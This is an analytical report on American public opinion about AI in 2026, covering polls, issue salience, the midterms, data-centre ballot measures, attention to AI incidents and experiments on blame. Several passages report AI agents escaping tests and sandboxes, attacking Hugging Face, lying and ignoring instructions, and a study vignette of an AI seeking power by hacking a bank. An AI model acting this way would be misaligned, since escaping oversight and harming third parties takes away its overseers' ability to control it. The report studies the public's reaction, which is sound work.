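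Reuters and Ipsos asked periodically about AI's impact on society from March 2026. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the share calling it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The September poll surveyed 1,277 adults, ended on September 20 and had a margin of error of 3 points. The margin for the change is therefore about 4 points if the August sample was similar. Detecting a three-point change four times out of five would have required about 4,000 people in each poll. The rise may be real, but these two polls are too small to establish it. The August poll also came after OpenAI's admission, so the comparison would have missed any immediate effect of the attack.

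Other September polls suggest a larger change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll for The Economist on September 18–21. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar trend that month, after a week of public warnings. Britain is a useful comparison because its voters were not deciding whether to punish Republicans in a midterm election.

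Even a large rise would not show which event caused it, because the attack, Coxon's resignation and the election campaign came so close together. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. Comparing them with the rest would not isolate the effect of the news either, because people already worried about AI probably read more about it. Worry that was already rising might also have kept rising without any incident.

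The same caution applies to the jump in concern that Pew recorded in 2023. The survey cannot show how much of it was due to ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, and how much to the coverage and expert warnings that followed.

When two ordinary polls are taken months apart, too many things besides an incident could explain a change in opinion. Researchers can measure an incident's effect better by interviewing the same people repeatedly, or by showing an account of the incident to a random half of a sample. If a survey happens to be under way when news breaks, they can also compare people interviewed just before and just after.

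### What people worry about

The public is much less concerned about extinction than about several other possible harms from AI. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 57% about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", 54% about privacy, 45% about the replacement of human jobs and 43% about mental health. Each person saw only ten of the fifteen possible harms, so these figures have a wider margin of error than the rest of the poll.

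Losing human oversight is the item on that list closest to loss of control, and its high score might encourage supporters of a halt. But a respondent could just as easily have been thinking of a bank that lets software refuse loans. When Quinnipiac asked more directly in September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Most Americans still thought people were the bigger danger two months after agents attacked a company that no person had told them to attack.

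Concern about children is harder to compare, because the relevant survey was about technology in general. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 79% were at least somewhat concerned about children's development, slightly fewer than the 84% concerned about misinformation. This is still consistent with legislators agreeing most easily on protecting children from chatbots.

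In most countries, too, jobs are a common worry. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a 37-country Pew survey that found pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality.

### A partisan gap on extinction

Americans' general unease about AI differed little by party in 2025. In Pew's June survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's analysis. Republicans had been the more concerned party in earlier years. Clearer Thinking, a research group, also found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its measure averaged 16 different worries, so a partisan divide over one of them might not show up.

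Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the Economist/YouGov poll later that month, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

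A change of president might explain this pattern, which an incident that frightened everyone equally would not produce. The Next Web cites a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. People who distrust the government overseeing a technology have more reason to worry about it. If that explains much of the gap, some of the liberals' concern could fade under a Democratic president, even if AI became no safer.

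The parties are closer on the speed of AI's progress. In a poll of 1,604 citizens that ended on June 1 (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of Independents said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

### How wording changes the answer

In 2026 the share of Americans with a positive view of AI ranged from 9% to 42%, depending on the survey. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, which lowers the positive share. Almost nobody gave a middle answer in the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

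| 2026 poll | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Neither, both or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October: bad or good for society | 57 | 42 | 1 |
| Quinnipiac, September: more harm or more good in daily life | 53 | 34 | 13 |
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited | 52 | 9 | 38 |
| YouGov, April: negative or positive effects on society | 46 | 31 | 25 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September: negative or positive impact on society | 39 | 11 | 50 |

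Most of the 18-point increase in opposition between the ABC and Reuters/Ipsos polls, taken a month apart, probably comes from differences in the answer options. But negative views were more common than positive ones in all five polls, so that finding does not depend on a particular wording.

Poll results on human survival vary even more. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure in April was 45%, for a question about AI causing the end of the human race. Events between the two polls may explain some of the gap, but "could potentially threaten" is also much easier to agree with. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI was likely.

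*Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes the criticism that YouGov's wording probably biases the answers. YouGov asked about concern, and people can be very concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely. This may matter less than it seems, because when YouGov also asked about likelihood in April 2023, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, almost the same share as were concerned.

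### Support for regulation, a slowdown and a ban

AI regulation is popular in principle. In YouGov's April poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". Only 31% in the YouGov poll supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, though 30% were unsure.

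Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew put the share at 63% in February 2026, in a survey of 5,119 adults (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), and AP-NORC put it at 64% in October (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Because different pollsters asked the two questions, the similar results don't prove that opinion stayed the same. YouGov got 71% from a similar question in May, at least seven points higher than either result.

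Fewer people support stopping AI development than slowing it. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

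A ban on superintelligence gets more support when people aren't offered a slowdown instead. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters in late September about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% opposed companies building it. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 30%, because a person can oppose superintelligence and still want companies to keep improving the AI they have. Supporters and opponents of a halt can therefore each cite a sound poll.

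The same firm surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. The report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers benefits and risks before people's overall position on advanced AI. If the questionnaire followed that order, respondents considered the risks before giving their overall view. AIPI (2026), from another advocacy group, mentions cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks when introducing a question about testing models before release. This ordering and wording probably raise support for restrictions, but measuring the effect would require putting a neutral version to a similar sample. Pollsters with no stake in the issue also find majorities for regulation, so these choices aren't needed to explain them.

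News organisations' questions can be lopsided too. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice in September 2026 and found a split of 73% to 23%. Few people will say they oppose developing AI safely, and neither question mentioned what they might have to give up. Fox's respondents also disagreed about who should regulate AI. In another Fox News poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. This view has hardly changed since 2023 and is a problem for anyone proposing a federal licensing agency.

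## Surveys and votes: how high AI ranked among public priorities

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast when pollsters ask them about it. Questions about priorities require people to weigh AI against their other concerns, and the answers can be very different. In March 2026, 61% of Americans worried "a great deal" about access to healthcare and its cost, according to Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*. In the same month, only 3% named healthcare when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. A low score on a question about priorities therefore means that few people think of the issue first, not that the public is indifferent to it.

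### The most important problem

Every month Gallup telephones at least about 1,000 adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology".

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts that category below 0.5% in May, June and July 2026 and at 1% in August and September. In September, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership and 13% named inflation. The July interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack may have caused the increase, but the increase is too small to tell.

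Suppose the share rose from 0.4% in July to 1.0% in August. With 1,000 people in each poll, the 95% margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √[(0.004 × 0.996 + 0.010 × 0.990) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the rise of 0.6. The real margin is wider because Gallup weights its samples. For July, Gallup (2026) gives a margin of 4 points with 1,200 people, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.8. Adjusting for this brings the margin for the change to about 1 point.

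Two months in a row at 1% are better evidence of a rise than one. If the shares stayed at 0.4% and 1.0%, combining the two polls on each side of the rise would cut the margin of error to about 0.7 points, still slightly more than the rise itself. Gallup rounds its figures, so the true change could be larger or smaller. The category had also reached 1% in April, three months before the attack, and then fallen back.

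Gallup may also have counted some fears about AI under other headings. Someone who expects AI to take their job might say "unemployment", but only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so including all of them would bring the total to just 2%. Electricity bills could account for more, since people who blame data centres for them would probably be among the 13% who named inflation. On the other hand, some people in the technology category may have meant smartphones or social media. Gallup also asked about problems "today", so someone who fears what AI will do in 2030 could give a different answer.

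Answers to the question do shift with sudden events. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 5% in March and 8% in April, during the war with Iran. Mentions of immigration rose from 10% to 20% between January and February. Mentions of technology showed no similar rise in the two months after the Hugging Face attack. Comparing an AI incident to a war sets a high standard, but a halt would also be an unusually large undertaking for a government.

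In early July, Pew asked registered voters an easier open question about which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% gave an economic answer and that AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. This survey also ended before the attack became public.

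### When AI is on the list

AI ranks much higher when pollsters offer it as an option. In October, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Gallup's October list of midterm issues included data-centre construction, which 30% of registered voters called extremely important, compared with 50% each for the top issues, the economy and healthcare (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*).

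Congressional staff rated voters' concern about AI much lower. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% picked AI and data centres, with almost no difference between the parties.

| 2026 survey | AI item | AI item (%) | Highest item (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September: most important problem, in people's own words | Computers and technology | 1 | Government, 30 |
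| Punchbowl News, April: staff choose voters' top three issues | AI and data centres | 6 | Inflation and cost of living, 93 |
| EconoTimes on Gallup, October: extremely important to vote | Data-centre construction | 30 | Economy and healthcare, 50 each |
| EconoTimes on AP-NORC, October: among the most important issues for vote | AI | 35 | Economy, 85 |

The large differences are mostly due to the questions. People in the AP-NORC poll could choose as many issues as they liked, and the five best-known results add up to 337%, so the average person chose at least three. A list also reminds people of issues they would not have thought of. Napolitan News Service (2026), which polls in both formats, consistently finds economic issues at the top either way, so the format probably matters most for issues further down.

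An importance rating also doesn't show what a voter wants. Someone eager for a new data centre and its jobs could call the issue extremely important. Ratings partly reflect people's general mood about politics, too. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, as one would expect of voters whose party is out of power.

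The staff survey is better evidence of what Congress believed than of what voters cared about. Staff could pick three issues, but only 5% picked voting rights and protecting democracy, slightly fewer than picked AI. On election day, about three in ten voters named the state of democracy as the most important issue facing the country, making it their second most common answer, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The wording and timing differed, but staff almost entirely missed this concern, and they could have been just as wrong about AI. Still, a member of Congress who hears from staff that voters don't care about AI has little reason to spend time on it.

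### The November 2026 midterms

Before the campaign, voters had no obvious way to change AI policy by voting. In July, 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. Of the twelve issues Daniller and colleagues asked about, the budget deficit had the next highest share agreeing with neither party, at 33%. Many of the 51% may not have known the parties' positions on AI.

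Democratic candidates then tried to make technology companies an issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. The group counted just two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to exaggerate the trend. But campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, so the advertisements are some evidence that the subject won votes.

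They most often tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Most were not about losing control of AI, though some candidates did warn about AI's dangers or call for a pause on building data centres. The general approach was to link AI to issues voters already ranked highly, which can work even if almost nobody names AI as the country's main problem.

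#### What the campaign groups bought

Most of the campaign money spent specifically on AI came from super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The industry-backed groups mainly wanted to block state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First led a rival network that favoured regulation.

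Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from campaign finance records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, as the industry's side wanted. But he said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and the industry groups were much more cautious afterwards. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

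Most of the Republicans backed by pro-industry super PACs lost in November, including in South Carolina, where the groups had made their biggest general-election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). All eleven candidates targeted by two groups hostile to the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, also lost. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry and $27.9 million from the industry's side.

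The results do not establish that voters punished the industry's allies, although Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won by wide margins almost everywhere, including in states where Republicans had long seemed safe, so a group that backed Republicans would have a bad record and one that opposed vulnerable Republicans a good record, whatever their advertisements said. The industry's opponents also spent about 60% more. To find an effect of AI, researchers would need to compare these candidates with similar ones in races the groups ignored.

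#### Data centres on the ballot

Voters gave a much clearer answer on data centres. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states went against the industry. Party loyalty can't easily explain such a lopsided result. Polling was similar, with Quinnipiac finding in September that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 21% supported one. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches at Quinnipiac University, as saying that AI faces a "public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address".

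These votes could slow AI companies down, since they train their models in data centres. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term bans that might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity (Hashim 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). That is a forecast, and companies may be able to build elsewhere, but the local votes may have limited frontier AI more than any of the incidents did. The votes are weak evidence of a warning shot, because opposition to data centres had become a majority view by March, before the Hugging Face attack, and someone can vote against a data centre over its electricity use without fearing the models inside it.

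#### Whether AI decided votes

Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, concluded that this was not "the AI election". AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News), supports this. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

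The best evidence against the idea that almost nobody votes on AI is an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can have several major factors and might have voted the same way without one of them. The question also combined AI with data centres, which affected many people's daily lives much more directly. The two polls are compatible if AI was a secondary reason for many voters and the main reason for few. A candidate in a close race might still worry about a secondary reason.

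### Whether low salience explains weak action

Governments have done a good deal about some issues that few voters put first. So the small number of voters who put AI first is not enough on its own to explain the lack of strong AI laws, though it is a popular explanation.

Trade shows that a government can maintain a major and costly policy when few people call the issue their main concern. President Trump raised tariffs on most imports in 2025, yet no more than 1% of respondents named foreign trade in Gallup's open question in any reading from the first nine months of 2026. Those readings came after the first tariffs, so they don't show what voters thought beforehand. Terrorism is a weaker example. It was also at 1% or below, and the United States still spends heavily on preventing it, but Congress set up much of the counterterrorism system after the September 11 attacks, when the public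 was preoccupied with terrorism.

Governments have also acted on AI when few people ranked the issue as the main problem. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, although fewer than one person in 200 named technology as the main problem that month. New York's legislature voted that same month to bar companion chatbots for minors, although "children's needs" was also below 0.5%. A problem can also rank high without being solved. Inflation has been near the top of Gallup's list all year, yet Khatib reports that petrol prices jumped 9.1% in September alone.

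So high salience is neither necessary for governments to act nor enough to guarantee results. In the tariff and export-control cases, officials already wanted to act and could do much of it without a new law. The chatbot bill needed a vote, but it required much less of the companies than a halt would. A halt or a licensing system would probably need new legislation, and opponents have shown they will spend millions on a single primary. Salience is likely to matter more for such legislation, because a legislator who takes on these opponents needs some reward from voters. Low salience therefore plausibly helps explain why Congress did not pass a halt, but it is a poor explanation for why the executive branch did not do more with the powers it had.

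Ballot measures avoid the problem because voters decide on data centres alone, without having to weigh AI against the economy, healthcare and Iran as they do when choosing a member of Congress. The vote is much like a poll, except that the result can become law. Broad concern was enough to win 40 of those 41 votes, even though hardly anyone ranked the issue first. Campaigners could try the same approach with state rules for frontier AI, but no local or state vote can impose a national or international halt.

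## Attention over time: whether repeated incidents dulled the reaction

The share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem barely rose after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Americans may have heard so many alarming AI stories that another one made little difference. Under this habituation hypothesis, each new incident of the same kind gets less coverage than the last, fades sooner and prompts fewer demands from politicians. The rival accumulation hypothesis is that each incident adds to public worry, which lasts until the next one. Concern would then be higher after each incident than before it, and a later incident could cause more alarm than an equally serious earlier one.

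Worry about AI can keep growing even as each new incident adds less to it, though the shrinking reactions can limit the total. If each incident adds 80% as much worry as the one before, the tenth adds only 13% as much as the first, but by then the total is about 4.5 times what the first produced. However many incidents follow, the total never exceeds five times what the first produced.

### More incidents or more reporting

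By 2026 there had been enough AI incidents for people to get used to them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database's editors number each record they add, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 additions between May and July 2026. The other figures below come from Atherton's other roundups, including those for autumn 2025 and the following winter, and from the database's home page in mid-November.

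| Period | Records added | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 | 60 |

Part of the increase comes from the editors adding old cases as well as new ones. Atherton explains that a cluster of records from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of old local news. Most of the records also have little to do with frontier AI. Of the 148 added between May and July, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and only 11 concerned agents, cybersecurity and similar misuse. Incidents resembling the Hugging Face attack were therefore a small share of the records.

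The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger monitor that automatically searches news in many languages. It logged a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month. These totals include some double counting. For example, the Hugging Face breach has two entries, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), from July, and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (OECD, 2026), from August. The monitor also includes an anonymous claim, labelled as unverified, that Claude had replaced most of a company's programmers (OECD).

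Even a correct count of news stories would partly measure journalists' interest. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a correction based on disease surveillance. The method estimates the delay between events and reports, and uses Google search data to separate a real increase in harm from a burst of publicity.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions. This was nearly double June's figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for the year so far at more than 1,600. Publicity about the Hugging Face incident probably led more people to report strange behaviour. But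 OpenAI admitted responsibility only on July 21. For publicity after that date to explain the whole increase, daily reports would have had to average three to four times June's rate for the rest of the month, so some of the rise was probably real.

The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more coverage but fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could be a sign of habituation, but it could also mean that the rest of AI news grew faster. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the incident coverage into 14 themes, some of which gained share, while some lost it and others came and went.

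### How fast attention fades

Researchers don't seem to have published how high attention peaked after individual AI incidents, or how long it took to fall by half. The AI Incident Database attaches news reports to each incident, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns against using the number of reports as a measure of attention. Often a single person submits many of the reports on an incident, and one of these submitters described stopping when the articles contained nothing new or when time ran out.

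There are measurements for other kinds of event. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that the use of hurricane hashtags typically fell by half every 5.3 days. If attention to the Hugging Face attack had faded at that rate from July 21, the share remaining after *t* days would have been

0.5^(*t* ÷ 5.3).

That gives 18% by August 3, when the first congressional letter and the letter from state attorneys general went out, and about 0.2% by September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. The September figure is probably too low even for a similarly famous hurricane, because attention to large storms fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

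A worse disaster doesn't necessarily hold attention for longer. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) tracked daily page views after aircraft crashes and found no significant relationship between the number of deaths and how quickly interest fell. For high-impact crashes, though, strong initial interest predicted more lasting interest. An AI disaster with many victims might therefore attract much more attention at its peak without giving legislators much more time before most people lost interest.

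*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, says that the GTG-1002 cyberattacks made front pages in November 2025. It describes urgency as "strangely absent" less than a month later and the story as nearly forgotten by the new year. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the usual pattern of fading news.

Many attacks got too little attention for the public to get used to them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or probably did, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. Of the 289 attacks it has recorded since 2023, only 57 had reports from two or more independent publishers.

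The Hugging Face story lasted longer than the GTG-1002 story because new developments kept coming. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within weeks, and the detailed reports came out in late August. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) described six more OpenAI incidents in mid-September. Ten days later, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Parekh wrote that one-off stories had come to feel like a "flood".

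I would expect any habituation to show up in this period, but the reactions are hard to compare. OpenAI released six cases at once, so journalists could cover them in one story. Most of the tens of thousands of episodes caused no known real-world harm, so a weaker reaction to them would be reasonable. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, complained that the Trump administration "hasn't done a thing", but the administration had done little about the original attack either. OpenAI reacted to the later discoveries by pausing training of its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh.

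### What happens when warnings repeat

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines, and attention moves to another problem. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and was not exciting enough to hold attention.

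AI agents escaping from tests fit Downs's first two conditions well, because few people have suffered from the escapes and many use the companies' products. They fit the third badly, because escaping machines make exciting news. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm usually survive it, and that the problem afterwards gets more attention on average than before its discovery. He set no timetable for the cycle, so a few quiet months would neither confirm nor refute his account.

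Studies of repeated warnings give more direct evidence of habituation. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms, probably because residents had stopped taking shelter. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths.

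Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and it kept falling. When the researchers varied the warning's appearance, the drop was much smaller.

People were meant to act on these warnings at once, for example by going to a basement or closing a program. Most readers of news about an escaped agent don't need to do anything, so the numbers don't apply directly to AI incidents. But the results suggest that an AI incident with no visible harm may affect people much as a false alarm does, even when the danger was real. They also suggest that people who have stopped responding to familiar kinds of incident may react strongly to one that looks different.

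### Why the Hugging Face attack broke through

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* discusses why the July attack caused such surprise. AI agents had already done most of the work in several cyberattacks, and Anthropic had disclosed in April that Mythos, after escaping a sandbox, posted on public web pages without being told to. People reacted more strongly in July than they had to these earlier incidents, which contradicts the simple explanation that they were getting used to AI hacking in general.

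The evidence better fits a version of this idea in which attention depends on an incident's novelty. Platformer called the attack the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out an attack of this kind. People had intended the earlier attacks, and Mythos had not broken into another company. The fifteen state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming". *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007), which followed a million users of a news-sharing website, likewise found that stories lose their audience as their novelty wears off, although it studied new stories rather than repeated warnings.

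Earlier incidents could also explain the reaction if they had primed people to take this one seriously. But officials who had grown more worried with each incident would probably have cited the earlier ones. The attorneys general cited earlier red flags inside OpenAI, and their use of the word "unprecedented" suggests that they saw the attack as new, though they may also have chosen the word for effect.

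Resignations from AI companies are a closer test of whether repetition dulls the reaction, because the warnings resembled each other. Mrinank Sharma's post drew fewer views than Jan Leike's, and Coxon's later post drew far more than either. Habituation would explain the drop from Leike to Sharma but not the rise to Coxon, while a steady build-up of concern would explain the rise but not the drop. Three cases prove little, but a weak reaction to one warning evidently doesn't prevent a strong reaction to the next.

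### Whether someone important has to call it important

The essay's own explanation is that incidents get attention when people with authority stress that they matter. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their July incidents prominently, while the Mythos escape was described in a 244-page technical document and the details of the Mexican breach came from little-known security companies. On this view, whether an incident becomes a warning shot depends partly on how people present it, and governments or companies could build systems to bring important incidents to officials' attention.

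The Hugging Face attack allows a partial test of this explanation because two companies announced it. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system, but the wider political reaction came only after OpenAI admitted, five days later, that the agents had come from its own tests. That order fits the explanation, but OpenAI's admission also added the most important fact about the attack, so officials may have responded to that fact rather than to OpenAI's prestige.

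Some evidence goes against the explanation. Anthropic published a dedicated report on GTG-1002 and got front-page coverage, but Congress responded only with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. According to the essay, JadePuffer never got beyond niche outlets, but it had appeared in Business Insider. Reuters and outside researchers made the German wiki case public before OpenAI confirmed it.

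OpenAI also emphasized the incident partly in response to the attention it already had. When it told Fortune (2026) on July 24 that the incident was "unprecedented" and "an important moment for AI safety", other AI executives were demanding details. Its president had avoided journalists' questions about the attack the day before.

A company's authority can draw attention to an incident without settling how people interpret it. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that opinion on OpenAI's announcement was split. According to Lawfare, another camp saw the attack mainly as proof of how good OpenAI's models were. That camp included the victim's chief executive, who called it "quite mind-blowing".

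I find the explanation plausible for why officials learn about some incidents and miss others, but much weaker for why they act. The author also chose the examples after seeing which ones had drawn attention, which makes almost any difference between them look like a cause.

### Whether worry can build without a single event

The 2026 essay that called the hope for a disaster "grim" makes the most direct case that smaller incidents can add up. It argues that these incidents and open letters can be enough because most people have not been paying attention.

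The essay gives another reason to expect AI to differ from problems that governments tackled only after a disaster. Politicians could usually put off dealing with those problems because their own lives weren't clearly at risk. The essay argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so politicians who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. Its best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

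One reader replied that most people's beliefs about such dangers are emotional, so an argument about self-interest won't move them, but vivid fictional scenarios might, without anyone having to die. The nuclear comparison has another problem for supporters of a halt. The governments that first recognised what the bomb could do tried to build it, and the United States and the Soviet Union later both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on how to do it.

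Polls also give reason to doubt that concern builds steadily, since Americans' concern about extinction fell after 2023 before it recovered. Some of that worry evidently faded as news coverage shifted to other subjects. A campaign that relies on gradual persuasion would have to raise concern faster than it fades until a legislature votes.

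## Experiments and court filings: who gets blamed when AI does harm

People equally alarmed by an AI incident can want very different responses, depending on whom they blame. Those who blame the user will see warnings and age limits as the obvious remedy. Those who blame an attacker will want policing and sanctions, and those who blame the company will want it to pay for the harm. A halt makes most sense to people who blame the technology itself, because they don't expect better users or more careful companies to solve the problem.

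### How people divide the blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American adults. Most participants read about an AI that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after talking to a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The scores did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame everyone fully.

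One experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown ordered it to break into the bank. In another, Brown asked it only to "generate money quickly", and it chose to steal. In a third, the AI also chose the goal, because it had inferred that money would increase its influence over society. A later experiment, with 159 people, added a careless developer to the scenario.

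| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI seeks power and chooses to hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Blame moved from the user to the AI when the AI chose the crime. The user's average blame score fell by 1.4 standard deviations and the AI's rose by 0.9. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. But participants blamed the power-seeking AI no more than the one that took a criminal shortcut. Safety researchers would see these as very different events, since an AI that seeks influence for its own sake is much closer to a takeover. If the public reacts as these participants did, people could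 mistake an early sign of that danger for an ordinary AI crime. The power-seeking AI may still have frightened people more, even though they didn't blame it more.

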